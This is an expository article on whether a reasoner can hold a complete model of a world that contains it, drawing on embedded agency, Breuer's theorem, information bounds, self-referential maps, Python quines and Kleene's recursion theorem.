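# Whether a reasoner can contain a model of a world that contains it

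## What it means to model a world that includes the modeller

A reasoner is any physical or computational system that stores information about a world and draws conclusions from it, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Its world model is the information inside it from which it can work out facts about that world. Theories of rational belief and choice usually place the reasoner outside its world, much as a player sits outside a video game and affects it only through the controller. Real reasoners are part of the world they model, so a complete model would have to include a self-model, a part that represents the reasoner itself. Several arguments from logic, physics and philosophy are meant to show that such a complete model is impossible.

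Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state the problem most briefly in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents (reasoners that also act) that are part of their own environment: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

The same survey gives the example of someone trying to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so any map the person draws will be wrong. This differs from the problem of the agent with the overfull head, which lacks room for its model. The map is one of the causes of the road's route, so a larger sheet of paper would not make it accurate.

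If $f(m)$ is the road that the builders lay after seeing map $m$, then an accurate map is one for which $f(m) = m$. Such a map is a *fixed point* of $f$, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. If the builders ignore the map, the only fixed point is the route they would have built anyway. If they follow any map they see, every map is a fixed point, so whatever the mapmaker draws will be accurate. If they always build something other than what the map shows, there is no fixed point.

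### A room with a robot and a lamp

Authors who ask whether a reasoner can contain a model of its world mean quite different things by "contain". A world consisting of one room, with only a robot and a lamp in it, is enough to show the differences. Time passes in ticks, and the lamp is either on or off. The robot has a light sensor, a general-purpose processor, an arm that can press the lamp's switch, and a memory of 1,000 bits. The first 200 bits hold the program that the processor runs, and the last bit controls the arm. Only the lamp and the memory bits ever change.

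The *state* of a system is a complete specification of how it is at one moment. For the room that takes 1,001 bits, one for the lamp and 1,000 for the robot. The room also follows a *deterministic law*, meaning that each state has only one possible successor: the processor carries out one step of its program, and if the arm bit is 1, the arm presses the switch and the lamp changes. For a whole universe, Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the condition as

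$$U_t = f_L(U_0),$$

where $U_0$ is the state of the universe at some starting time, $U_t$ is its state at any later time, and $f_L$ is a law-like function that gives exactly one later state for each earlier one.

This function must take the state of the whole room as its input. The lamp's next setting depends on the robot's arm as well as the lamp's present setting, and the arm's movement depends on the robot's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* makes the same point with an example about starlight. Mary looks up one night and notices Sirius, a bright star. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would see it, because the light was still on its way from outside. A model of the room that left out the robot would likewise eventually mispredict the lamp's setting.

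*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives a general form of this set-up. Wolpert writes the state of a universe as a pair $(w, n)$, where $w$ is the environment and $n$ is a computer inside it. An evolution function $g(t, w_0, n_0) = (w_t, n_t)$ gives the state after $t$ steps. In the room, $w$ is the lamp's single bit and $n$ is the robot's thousand bits. Unlike the robot, Wolpert's computers can add any finite amount of memory as often as a calculation requires, which matters for many theorems.

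Growing memory gives them the power of a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape of squares whose symbols are its data, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules that is its program. Each rule applies to one internal condition and one symbol under the head, and specifies what the head prints, which way it moves and which condition comes next.

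Turing then found a way to write programs as data, using an *encoding*, a rule for writing things as strings of symbols. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, Turing's encoding turns the rule "in condition 1, on a blank square, print a blank, move right and go to condition 2" into the letters DADDRDAA, and then, with a digit for each letter, into 31335311. A machine's encoded rules are strung together into one long number unique to that machine. Another machine can read the description from its tape and imitate the first machine step by step.

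A function is *computable* if some program works out its value for every input and always finishes. The definition puts no limit on time or memory, so a function can be computable even if no computer anyone could build could finish the calculation. The room's law is computable because the room has finitely many states, so a table could list the successor of each. The table would have $2^{1001}$ lines, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

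### Six meanings of "contain a model"

*Knowing the laws* requires little of the robot. A compact statement of how the processor, the arm and the switch work might fit in a small part of its memory. Because that statement would hold for every state the room could be in, it carries no information about which state the room is in now, so a robot that knew only the laws would not know whether the lamp was on.

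The remark about the agent's head applies to *storing the exact present state*. The robot would need a record that, under some agreed encoding, specifies the lamp's setting and all 1,000 bits of memory, including the bits that hold the record. Writing the record also changes the memory it has to describe. Such a record is still possible in particular cases. An encoding could reserve one short string for one particular state of the whole room, and the description would be complete and correct if the robot's memory held that string when the room was in exactly that state.

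It is also unclear how much a reasoner may have to derive from its record and still count as containing the facts. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of one chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the possibility of a reasoner that is smaller than its world and knows the true physics and the initial conditions, but can infer their consequences only very approximately. Suppose the room started with the lamp off and the memory blank except for a simple program. This starting state is easy to write down, and together with the law it fixes every later state, including today's. Whether the robot then "contains" today's state depends on whether one counts what it could in principle derive, or only what it can look up.

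A robot that has to cope with any state of the room needs more than a lucky match between one string and one state. It has to *tell every possible state from every other*, which requires each state to have memory contents that go with it alone. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can do this for a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or by chance. In the room, two states that differ only in the lamp leave the robot with identical memory contents, so it cannot tell them apart. The theorem concerns present states, so it does not rule out an accurate record of what the lamp was doing a minute ago.

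*Predicting a future state before it occurs* imposes a deadline, and it also matters whether the predictor is inside or outside the world it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictability. An *external predictor* is outside the world it predicts and has no effect on it. The classic example is the intelligence Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in the early nineteenth century, which would know all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse the data well enough to see the whole future as plainly as the past. A programmer who simulated the room on a computer elsewhere, and kept the results from the robot, would be an external predictor of the room.

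The robot is an *embedded predictor*, meaning it is part of the world it predicts. When it writes "lamp on at tick 20" into its memory at tick 10, the writing is an event in the room, and its effects follow from the law like those of any other event. If the arm's later movements depend on what the robot wrote, only a fixed point will come true, and a program that defied every prediction would leave no fixed point. Rummens and Cuypers also require the prediction to exist at a definite time before the event. Otherwise a predictor could wait until the lamp had no time left to respond, and they doubt that this counts as prediction.

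*Having one's own code as data* concerns only the first 200 bits of the robot's memory, which hold its program. The program has its code as data if it can use those bits as an input, to copy them, search them, or work out what the program would do with other memory contents. The code is much smaller than the state, which also includes the lamp and the other 800 bits. A record of the whole memory may go out of date when the robot makes it, but a copy of the code does not, as long as the program doesn't rewrite itself. The code can't be worked out from the law of the room, because the same processor, arm and switch would follow the same law with a different program in those 200 bits. A program can also have its code without having worked out what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe a toy world of two short programs, one for an agent and one for its universe, each able to refer to the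 other's text. The agent has a complete description of this world, but it still has to search for proofs about what follows from each of its possible actions.

A reasoner might have a list of hypotheses about its world, with a probability for each, rather than a single picture. Suppose each hypothesis on the robot's list gives odds for the light sensor's next reading. After the reading, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. We can require the robot to *give the true world some probability*, however small, so that evidence can raise it. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth.

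It isn't obvious that any list of hypotheses, however long, can include a true one about the room. The lamp depends on the arm, the arm depends on what the robot concludes, and the robot reaches its conclusions by a calculation over the whole list. A true hypothesis would therefore have to reproduce the result of a calculation in which it takes part. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a failure of this kind in AIXI, an idealised agent of Hutter's that has unlimited computing power and a hypothesis for every computable world. AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than any world on its list, so a history that includes those actions comes from a process that is not on the list.

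According to Demski and Garrabrant, if the truth is missing from the robot's list of hypotheses, its cumulative forecasting score would still never fall more than a fixed amount behind that of any hypothesis on the list, but its probabilities might swing back and forth forever without settling. The requirement that the list include the truth is harder to meet when there is a second robot in the room. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses how all the players of a game can hold consistent beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others will in fact find best.

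An argument against one of these six things need not count against the others. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and cannot hold enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. Rummens and Cuypers set these limits on capacity aside by granting their predictor unlimited storage, perfect measurements and unlimited calculating power, then argue on other grounds that it still cannot predict some events. If they are right, more memory would not let the robot predict such events. Likewise, a proof that the robot cannot store the state of the whole room would not show that it cannot predict the lamp, whose state is a single bit. With its arm disconnected, the robot could always predict correctly that the lamp will stay on, without knowing the law or its own code. It could do so even if its processor worked partly by chance,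 which would make the room non-deterministic. And a robot that has the law, its code and the exact starting state may not finish calculating before the lamp changes.

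## Whether a part has room to describe the whole

The robot in the room has 1,000 bits of memory, but the state of the room takes 1,001 bits to specify. A slightly bigger memory would not help, because the extra memory would be part of the room and would have to be described too. This is easier to check in a smaller world made of ten cells in a row, each black or white. The first four cells are the reasoner, and the other six are everything else.

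### Sixteen reasoner states and 1,024 worlds

Ten two-valued cells have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states, while the reasoner's four cells have only $2^4 = 16$. The counting argument needs three premises to derive a limit on the reasoner from these numbers. The first is that the reasoner's information about the present world lies entirely in its own four cells, so two different descriptions require two different states of those cells. The second is that the six outer cells can take any setting regardless of the state of the inner four, so each reasoner state is compatible with $2^6 = 64$ states of the world. The third is that a complete description must single out one state of the world.

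Any code for reading descriptions off the reasoner's four cells assigns at most one world to each of their 16 patterns. It therefore describes at most 16 of the 1,024 possible worlds and leaves at least 1,008 without a description. Even when the cells do describe a world, the reasoner may not be in it. Suppose its cells are black, white, white, black, and the code assigns a world to that pattern. The reasoner may be in that world or in any of the 63 others where its cells look the same.

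A larger reasoner can narrow down the state of the world further, but it can't single out one state unless it is the whole world. If the world has $n$ binary cells and the reasoner has $m$ of them, each reasoner state is compatible with $2^{n-m}$ world states. In a world of ten cells, a reasoner with eight cells leaves four possible world states, and one with nine leaves two.

The shortage is much worse for a reasoner that is unsure which world it is in. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent larger than its environment could hold every way the environment might be, as Bayesian accounts of uncertainty require. For the ten cells, that means storing a probability for each of 1,024 states. Because the probabilities add up to one, 1,023 numbers are enough, but the reasoner has only four bits to store them in.

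### Breuer's theorem

Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system containing that observer, however many states there are. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (Mayburov, 2012) restates the theorem and describes the two maps it uses. The restriction map $R$ takes a state of the whole world and keeps only the observer's part. In the ten-cell world, it deletes the last six cells. The inference map $I$ takes a state of the observer to the set of world states that the observer can infer from it.

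These inferences have to be consistent with the state the observer is in when it makes them. If an observer in state $r$ infers that the world may now be in state $w$, then $w$ must be a state in which the observer is in state $r$:

$$w \in I(r) \;\Rightarrow\; R(w) = r.$$

An observer whose cells are all white, for example, cannot correctly infer a present world in which those cells are all black.

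The other premise is that the rest of the world can vary while the observer stays the same, so there are two different world states, $w$ and $w'$, with $R(w) = R(w')$. Suppose the observer could identify both of them exactly. Then it would infer only $w$ from some observer state $r_1$ and only $w'$ from some observer state $r_2$. The consistency condition requires that $r_1 = R(w)$ and $r_2 = R(w')$, so $r_1 = r_2$. The observer would then have to infer only $w$ and also only $w'$ from the same state, which is impossible.

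The consistency condition applies only to the present, so this proof doesn't limit records of the past. The counting argument still limits them, because 16 different records are too few to distinguish 1,024 past states.

Nothing in the proof refers to how the world changes. It compares possible states at a single moment, so it makes no difference whether a deterministic law or a run of chance events leads from one moment to the next. The theorem also holds in quantum mechanics, although restriction works differently there. Two quantum systems can be in an entangled state, a joint state that does not consist of one state for each system. A simple example has the form

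$$a_1|1\rangle|1\rangle + a_2|2\rangle|2\rangle,$$

where $|a_1|^2$ and $|a_2|^2$ are the probabilities that a measurement will find both systems in condition 1 or both in condition 2. The usual restriction to one of the systems keeps these two probabilities and drops everything else about $a_1$ and $a_2$. Many different joint states therefore have the same restriction, and an observer that is one of the two systems cannot tell them apart. To find the difference, somebody outside would have to measure both systems jointly. Breuer drew the corollary that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system.

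Mayburov disagrees with Breuer about which restriction applies to a single measurement, as opposed to a long series, and argues that the observer's restricted state is random. On either view, the observer's state does not uniquely determine the state of the whole.

The theorem is narrower than the slogan that a system cannot measure itself. The theorem holds even if an observer can tell many states of its world apart, as long as there is one pair it cannot. The slogan matters in relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation that describes each system relative to another. The physicist Carlo Rovelli has claimed that the slogan follows from impossibility theorems. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) notes that critics have disputed whether such theorems apply to self-measurement, and adopts the slogan as an axiom instead.

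### When the outside is not free to vary

Both arguments assume that the outer cells can change while the reasoner's cells stay the same. Suppose instead that, by a law of the ten-cell world, cells 5 to 8 always match cells 1 to 4, and cells 9 and 10 always match cells 1 and 2. Then only 16 states of the world are possible, and each has a different reasoner state. The reasoner's four cells specify the whole world exactly, including themselves, so both arguments fail.

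The robot's light sensor could do the same on a small scale. If one of the robot's memory bits always matches the lamp, no two possible states of the room differ only in the lamp, so the robot's 1,000 bits determine all 1,001. This works only while the match is perfect. If the lamp can change a tick before the sensor registers it, the robot again cannot tell two possible states apart.

Suppose the law of the ten-cell world is reversible, meaning that two different states never lead to the same next state. If all 1,024 states are possible today, all 1,024 will be possible tomorrow, and no match between the reasoner and the rest can form. A match can form if the reasoner's cells always start out white. Then only 64 world states are possible at the start, all with the same reasoner state. If the law copies cells 5 to 8 into the four white cells, there are still 64 possible worlds, but they are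 now spread over 16 reasoner states, four worlds to each. The reasoner's state now determines eight of the ten cells, namely its own four and the four it copied. The copying has used up its blank memory, and cells 9 and 10 are still undetermined.

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, found a similar dependence on starting conditions in a model of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer in the model is a group of particles, and some or all of their properties serve as its record. The observer learns about another object through a physical interaction that makes its record match some property of the object. The interaction starts with a measuring system in a "ready state". The observer may have complete information about this state, partial information (the positions but not the momenta, for instance) or none. No physical process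 in the model can make a ready state more informative.

What the observer can learn also depends on whether the measurement must be repeatable, meaning that doing it again would give the same answer. An observer with no information about the ready state learns nothing from repeatable measurements. One with partial information learns at most half of the object's variables, even if its record is its own entire state, and one with complete information faces no limit. If the measurement need not be repeatable, an observer with partial information and a complete record can learn everything about the object's state before the interaction or, by a different interaction, everything about its state afterwards. The earlier state is generally easier to learn, because the observer can swap states with the object, which gives it a perfect record of the object's earlier state but destroys the original.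 Knowing the later state requires the same information to be in both the object and the record at once.

These limits apply even to an observer much larger than the object, so they do not result from a lack of room. A reasoner with plenty of memory may still be unable to learn what it wants to know.

The same model also raises a doubt about the ten-cell world whose law fixes the outer cells. A record is informative only to someone who knows which interaction produced it and the measuring system's initial state. Gonda and colleagues give their observers this background knowledge without requiring them to store it in the record. Similarly, the reasoner's four cells specify the other six only for someone who knows the law. An outsider who had the law written down could work out the state of the whole world from those four cells, but the reasoner would have to store the law in the same cells,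 which are already full.

Known physics doesn't seem to contain a law of this kind. If a pebble on a planet of another star had rolled a metre to the left this morning, every atom in a brain on Earth could be just as it is now, because even light from the pebble would not have reached Earth yet.

### Worlds with short descriptions

The counting argument shows that a reasoner cannot have a description ready for every possible world. It may still have one for the world it is in, if that world has a short description. For example, a few words are enough to describe a row of a million white cells.

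The usual measure of this is *algorithmic complexity*, which Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, define as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|c| : U(c) = x\}.$$

Here $x$ is the string, $c$ is a program of length $|c|$, and $U$ is a universal machine, one that can run any program. Choosing a different $U$ changes the complexity by at most an amount that does not depend on $x$.

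Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. To shorten one of them by more than $k$ bits, we need a description of fewer than $n - k$ bits, and the number of those is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-k-1} = 2^{n-k} - 1.$$

Each description belongs to at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. For a world of a million cells, 20 bits is a tiny saving, but fewer than one such world in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) has a description that saves more than that.

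These odds hold only if every arrangement of the world is equally likely, which is not the case for a world that develops from a simple beginning under a simple law. One can describe such a world's present state briefly by giving the law, the starting state and the number of steps since the start. A million steps add only about 20 bits. If the law involves chance, the description is longer because it must also include the outcomes. A thousand tosses of a fair coin typically add about a thousand bits.

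A short description inside a world must also be true of the part of the world that holds it. Suppose that, under a code for the ten cells, the reasoner's four cells mean "repeat this pattern until the row is full." If those four are black, white, white, black, they completely describe a row in which cells 5 to 8 show the same pattern and cells 9 and 10 are black and white. If the outer cells happen to match, the description is correct for all ten cells, including the four that hold it.

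The reasoner's description of its world is true and complete in this case, but no law makes the outer cells match, so the same reasoner state also occurs in 63 worlds where the description is wrong. Breuer's theorem therefore still applies. The reasoner might have some other reason to trust the description, such as a well-founded belief that worlds with simple patterns are more common.

### Infinite worlds

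An infinite whole can be the same size as one of its parts. The even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, yet one can pair every whole number $n$ with the even number $2n$ and have none left over on either side. An infinite reasoner could use this pairing to store a copy of an infinite world. Number the world's cells 0, 1, 2 and so on, let the reasoner consist of all the even-numbered cells, and let cell $2n$ always have the same colour as cell $n$:

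$$c_{2n} = c_n.$$

The reasoner's cells 2, 6 and 10 then show the colours of cells 1, 3 and 5, which are outside it. Its cells 4, 8 and 12 show the colours of cells 2, 4 and 6, which are part of it, and cell 0 shows its own colour. Every cell in the world has a counterpart in the reasoner, so the reasoner contains an exact model of the whole world, including the model itself.

Breuer's theorem would not apply to this world because the rule $c_{2n} = c_n$ stops the odd-numbered cells from changing while the even-numbered ones stay the same. Having infinitely many cells gives the reasoner enough room for a copy of the world, but doesn't ensure that the copy matches. Without the rule, the reasoner would have just as many cells, but a change in cell 1 could leave all of them as they were, and the reasoner could not tell the two worlds apart.

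### How much room physics allows

Real reasoners have finite memories. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on the entropy $S$ of a physical system with energy $E$ that fits inside a sphere of radius $R$:

$$S \le \frac{2\pi k_B E R}{\hbar c}.$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Entropy measures how many distinct states are available to the system, and dividing $S$ by $k_B \ln 2$ converts it to bits. For a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of 10 centimetres, with all its mass counted as energy, the limit is about $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Black holes reach the limit, but ordinary computers fall far below it.

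In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimated how many bits the universe can store, counting only the part from which information could have reached us since the big bang. If all the matter in that region turned into radiation, the arrangement with the most available states, its entropy would amount to about $10^{90}$ bits. If gravity can store information as well, Bekenstein's limit and a related conjecture about surface areas raise the figure to about $10^{120}$ bits. Lloyd cautioned that an accurate figure for gravity would require a full quantum theory of gravity, which did not exist.

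The one-kilogram computer falls short of even the lower figure by a factor of nearly $10^{48}$. Lloyd estimated, deliberately on the high side, that all the computers in existence in 2001 could store about $10^{21}$ bits. He also gave three readings of the figures for the universe. They are the most bits that a computer built from all the matter in the universe could store, and the fewest that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. A computer large enough to simulate the universe would therefore need all the matter in it. The third reading, which Lloyd thought potentially more controversial, treats the universe itself as a computer and the figures as the number of bits in its computation.

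An estimate of capacity is not an estimate of the shortest description, however. Lloyd's $10^{90}$ bits would be enough to pick out any one of the states available to matter. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws, a description of its actual state might be far shorter, although nobody could look up the position of a particular atom in it without an enormous calculation. (Whether a computer could carry out that calculation for a world that includes the computer is a separate problem.)

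Lewandowski and colleagues studied this shortage of room as a problem in machine learning. Researchers who study agents that never stop learning often start from the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it. They usually represent this by putting an artificial cap on the agent's memory or computing power. In Lewandowski and colleagues' work, the limit comes from the agent being part of its world. The agent is a pattern in a finite part of an infinite environment that can run any program. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such an agent can be any finite size, but it always has finitely many internal states, so there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce.

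They then proposed a goal called interactivity, which rewards an agent for future behaviour that is complex but becomes predictable given its past. They proved that an agent's capacity limits its score, and that an agent pursuing a practical version of the goal scores lower than it could if it stops learning. The capacity limit is the counting argument applied to an infinite environment. The result about learning depends more on the choice of goal. The practical version scores an agent by the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen predictor and those of one that keeps learning, so an agent whose predictor stops changing scores zero by definition.

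In one set of experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had full control over what it had to predict. Policies built from deep linear networks maintained their scores and did better with more layers, while the scores of standard nonlinear networks collapsed. The agent's capacity limited how well it could do, even though it only had to predict its own behaviour.

### A map that has to show itself

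Another argument against complete self-models is that they would require an endless series of copies, even if there were plenty of room. The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave the best-known version in 1899. Suppose someone draws a perfect map of England on the ground in England. The map is now part of England, so it must show itself, and the smaller map inside it must show a still smaller one, and so on without end. Royce did not find this regress absurd and used it to illustrate how an infinite whole can correspond exactly to a part of itself, as the whole numbers correspond to the even ones.

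If the maps are drawn in ink, the series soon has to stop. A 1:1000 map of a square region 10 kilometres across, placed somewhere inside that region, is 10 metres across. The map of the map is 1 centimetre across, the next is 10 micrometres, and the fourth is 10 nanometres, or about a hundred atoms in a row. The fifth would be a hundredth of a nanometre across, which is smaller than an atom.

The nested maps take up no extra ground, because each lies inside the one before, but they require infinitely fine detail, which a memory made of bits does not have. A record of $m$ bits cannot contain both a bit-for-bit copy of itself and at least one bit about something else, because that would take at least $m + 1$ bits.

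One point of the region lies exactly on top of its own image on the map. Measure distances from the region's western edge, and suppose that the western edge of the map is 3,996 metres from it. A place $x$ metres from the region's edge then appears on the map at

$$f(x) = 3{,}996 + \frac{x}{1000}.$$

This equals $x$ only when $x = 4{,}000$, so a place 4,000 metres from the edge appears on the map at a point that is also 4,000 metres from the edge. The same calculation from south to north gives the point's other coordinate, and all the nested maps close in on that point. It is a fixed point, like the accurate map of the unfinished road. Unlike the road example, a map that lies flat inside the region it shows always has exactly one fixed point, because it shrinks all distances by the same factor.

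*Limited resolution* is one of several ways to stop the series. If the mapmaker's smallest dot is a tenth of a millimetre wide and represents 10 centimetres of ground, the map appears on itself as a patch 100 dots across. The next map inside that patch would be a tenth of a dot wide, so the mapmaker can leave it out. The finished map is accurate to within 10 centimetres everywhere, including where the map itself lies, but it does not record its own individual dots. Any self-model that saves room in this way leaves something out.

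*Compression* keeps the detail without storing every nested map separately, because each is a copy of the whole picture at a thousandth of the size. One finite instruction can define the whole infinite series: draw the region, then repeat the finished picture a thousand times smaller with its corner at a specified point. A reasoner's memory may be much harder to compress, because most of what it holds could be unrelated facts about other things.

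The mapmaker can also use *a pointer in place of a copy*. At the spot where the map lies, the mapmaker could write "for this part, see the map itself", and a reader could then look at the sheet directly. A reasoner could likewise refer to its own memory, which it can already read, instead of storing a second version. Demski and Garrabrant's remark that a detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent is true of a copy, but a pointer can be very small.

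A reasoner that uses a pointer to refer to its own memory doesn't have to describe that memory, but it still has to describe the rest of the world. The four-cell reasoner can't do this, because the six outer cells don't fit into its four. The robot can, because only the lamp is left to describe, and one bit is enough for that. Whether a part has room to describe the whole therefore depends mostly on how much is outside it.

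A reasoner also has to be able to read what it points to. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that no observer can do this perfectly for every fact about itself. Suppose an observer can test some property of its own state without ever making a mistake. It is then a perfect tester of that property, which is another fact about itself that it would have to be able to test if it had complete self-knowledge. Aerts requires any such test to have a reversed version, in which "yes" and "no" are swapped. This leads to a case in which the observer correctly answers "no" when asked whether it is a perfect tester. But a correct answer is what a perfect tester would give, so the answer should have been "yes".

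The proof resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and a critic could reject the requirement about reversed tests. Its conclusion is also modest, since Aerts allows that observers can be right about themselves with high probability. He also allows that a second observer might confirm that the first is perfect, although the second would face the same question about itself.

Reading can also change what the reasoner reads. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, observes that classical physics allows this disturbance to be arbitrarily small, for instance when a very light part measures a very heavy one. In quantum mechanics, every measurement involves an exchange of at least a certain minimum size, so the disturbance cannot shrink to nothing. These difficulties concern the reasoner's changing state, but its program can stay the same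 while it runs. Svozil also proves that a deterministic system able to run any program can contain a complete description of its own program.

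## How a program can obtain its own code

A program cannot obtain its own code simply by including all of it as quoted text. Suppose a program consists of a print instruction and some text in quotation marks. For the program to print all of its own code, the quoted text must include the print instruction, the quotation marks and the quoted text itself. Gladychev (2019), in *Computer Viruses*, shows that each attempt to fill in the missing part leaves a new missing part inside it, so the program expands without end.

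A *quine*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its complete source code without reading it from a file or anywhere else outside the program. Programmers have written quines in hundreds of languages. Yanofsky (2003), in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, describes why this is puzzling. Constructing a machine that outputs its own description seems to require knowing the description before constructing the machine.

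### A program that prints itself

This is a quine in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half of the line stores a template of 21 characters under the name `s`. The second half, `print(s % s)`, fills in the template and prints the result. When a percent sign stands between two pieces of text, Python fills the gaps in the left-hand text with the right-hand text. The template has one gap, `%r`, which Python fills with the template itself, in quotation marks. Python also turns the template's double percent sign into a single one.

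Since `s` is on both sides of the percent sign, Python fills the gap in the template with the template itself. The result is `s = `, followed by the template in quotation marks and then `; print(s % s)`, which together are the 41 characters of the program.

The template contains the rest of the program's text and a gap where the template itself belongs, so it is not a copy of the program. The instruction uses the template twice, first as the pattern to fill in and then as the text that goes into the gap.

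A program that can build its own text need not print it. The next one reports its own length, using Python's `len`, which counts the characters in a text:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

Filling the template with itself again produces the full text of the program, and the program prints the number 51, which is correct.

Adding the five characters `len()` to the quine lengthens the program by ten, because they appear once in the instruction and once in the template. The template has a gap where a copy of itself would go, so they do not appear a third time. Writing a long program this way roughly doubles its length.

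Even that doubling is avoidable. Python's `exec` runs a piece of text as a program, so nearly all the instructions can go inside the quotation marks:

```
s='me="s=%r;exec(s)"%s;print(len(me))';exec(s)
```

This version prints 46. It stores its own full text in the variable `me`, which any later instructions can use. The code that rebuilds the text takes up 32 characters, however long the rest of the program is. A program of 10,000 characters could obtain its own code by adding those 32, plus a few more to handle things like line breaks, which Python writes differently inside quotation marks.

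### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, before there were any electronic computers, that a construction of this kind is always possible. Write $\varphi_e(x)$ for the output of program $e$ on input $x$. In the form that Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, uses, the *recursion theorem* says that for every program $p$ with two inputs there is a program $e$ with one input such that

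$$\varphi_e(x) = \varphi_p(e, x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

(If one side never produces an output, neither does the other.) On the right, $p$ receives the text of $e$ as its first input, while $e$ on the left gives the same result from $x$ alone. A programmer can therefore write $p$ as if it will receive the text of the finished program as an input, then replace $p$ with an $e$ that does not need that input.

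If $p$ prints its first input, $e$ is a quine. Jones also describes a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Gladychev obtains a simple computer virus from a $p$ that replaces every program on a computer with its first input. The resulting $e$ overwrites every program with a copy of itself.

The proof uses a tool that Jones calls a *specialiser*. From a program $r$ with two inputs and a text $t$, it makes a program $S(r,t)$ that already has $t$ written into it as the first input:

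$$\varphi_{S(r,t)}(x) = \varphi_r(t, x).$$

A specialiser is easy to write because it only has to replace the request for the first input with a line that sets that input to $t$.

Given $p$, write a program $q$ whose inputs are a program $r$ and a text $x$. It first works out $S(r,r)$, which is $r$ with its own text written into it, and then does to $S(r,r)$ and $x$ whatever $p$ would do:

$$\varphi_q(r, x) = \varphi_p(S(r,r), x).$$

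Now let $e = S(q,q)$. Then

$$\varphi_e(x) = \varphi_{S(q,q)}(x) = \varphi_q(q,x) = \varphi_p(S(q,q),x) = \varphi_p(e,x).$$

The second step uses the rule for the specialiser, and the third uses the definition of $q$ with $q$ in place of $r$. The other two steps only replace $e$ with $S(q,q)$ or the reverse. In the Python quine, the template corresponds to $q$, and filling the template with itself corresponds to $S(q,q)$.

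Hartley Rogers gave the theorem another form. Let $f$ be any computable function that turns every program into a program. Then there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly like $f(e)$:

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

This is a fixed point of behaviour, so the texts of $e$ and $f(e)$ may differ. Suppose $f$ adds an instruction to print the letter A at the start of every program. That changes what most programs do, but a program that prints A forever behaves the same with the added instruction.

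Rogers's form follows from Kleene's by choosing a $p$ that computes $f(e)$ from its first input and runs the result on $x$. Kleene's follows from Rogers's by setting $f(e) = S(p,e)$. The first derivation needs an interpreter, a program that can run any other program from its text, but Kleene's proof of his own form does not. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) cites a detailed comparison by Moelius, who concluded that Kleene's form is the more natural and general.

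Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2009) give an even shorter proof of Rogers's form in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*. They assume a language with one command that returns the text of the running program and another that runs any text as a program. The required $e$ is then a program that gets its own text, applies $f$ to it and runs the result. The first command is legitimate because an interpreter must have access to a program's text to run it. Programs in ordinary languages can be translated into this language and back, so the result holds for ordinary languages too.

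Gladychev points out that real programs can often read their own text from a file. Similarly, the robot in the room can read the 200 bits of memory that hold its program. In both cases, the program uses a pointer to its code instead of a second copy. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can obtain its own code even on a machine that doesn't let it read its stored code.

A program can obtain its own text quickly. Jones carries out the construction in a language without loops or tests, where every program finishes in a fixed number of steps. Running the text can take far longer. Jones reports that Amtoft and colleagues used Kleene's construction to write a program that computed the factorial $n! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$ by running its own text to find $(n-1)!$ and multiplying the result by $n$. The interpreter interpreted itself $n$ levels deep, and the running time grew exponentially.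 Amtoft and colleagues avoided this by adding commands like those of Durand and colleagues to the language, so that the interpreter already running could do the work at every level.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine like itself out of loose parts, which is a physical version of the puzzle. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves. This is evidence against the plausible argument that a builder needs both a complete plan of its product and the equipment to follow the plan, so the product should always be simpler than the builder.

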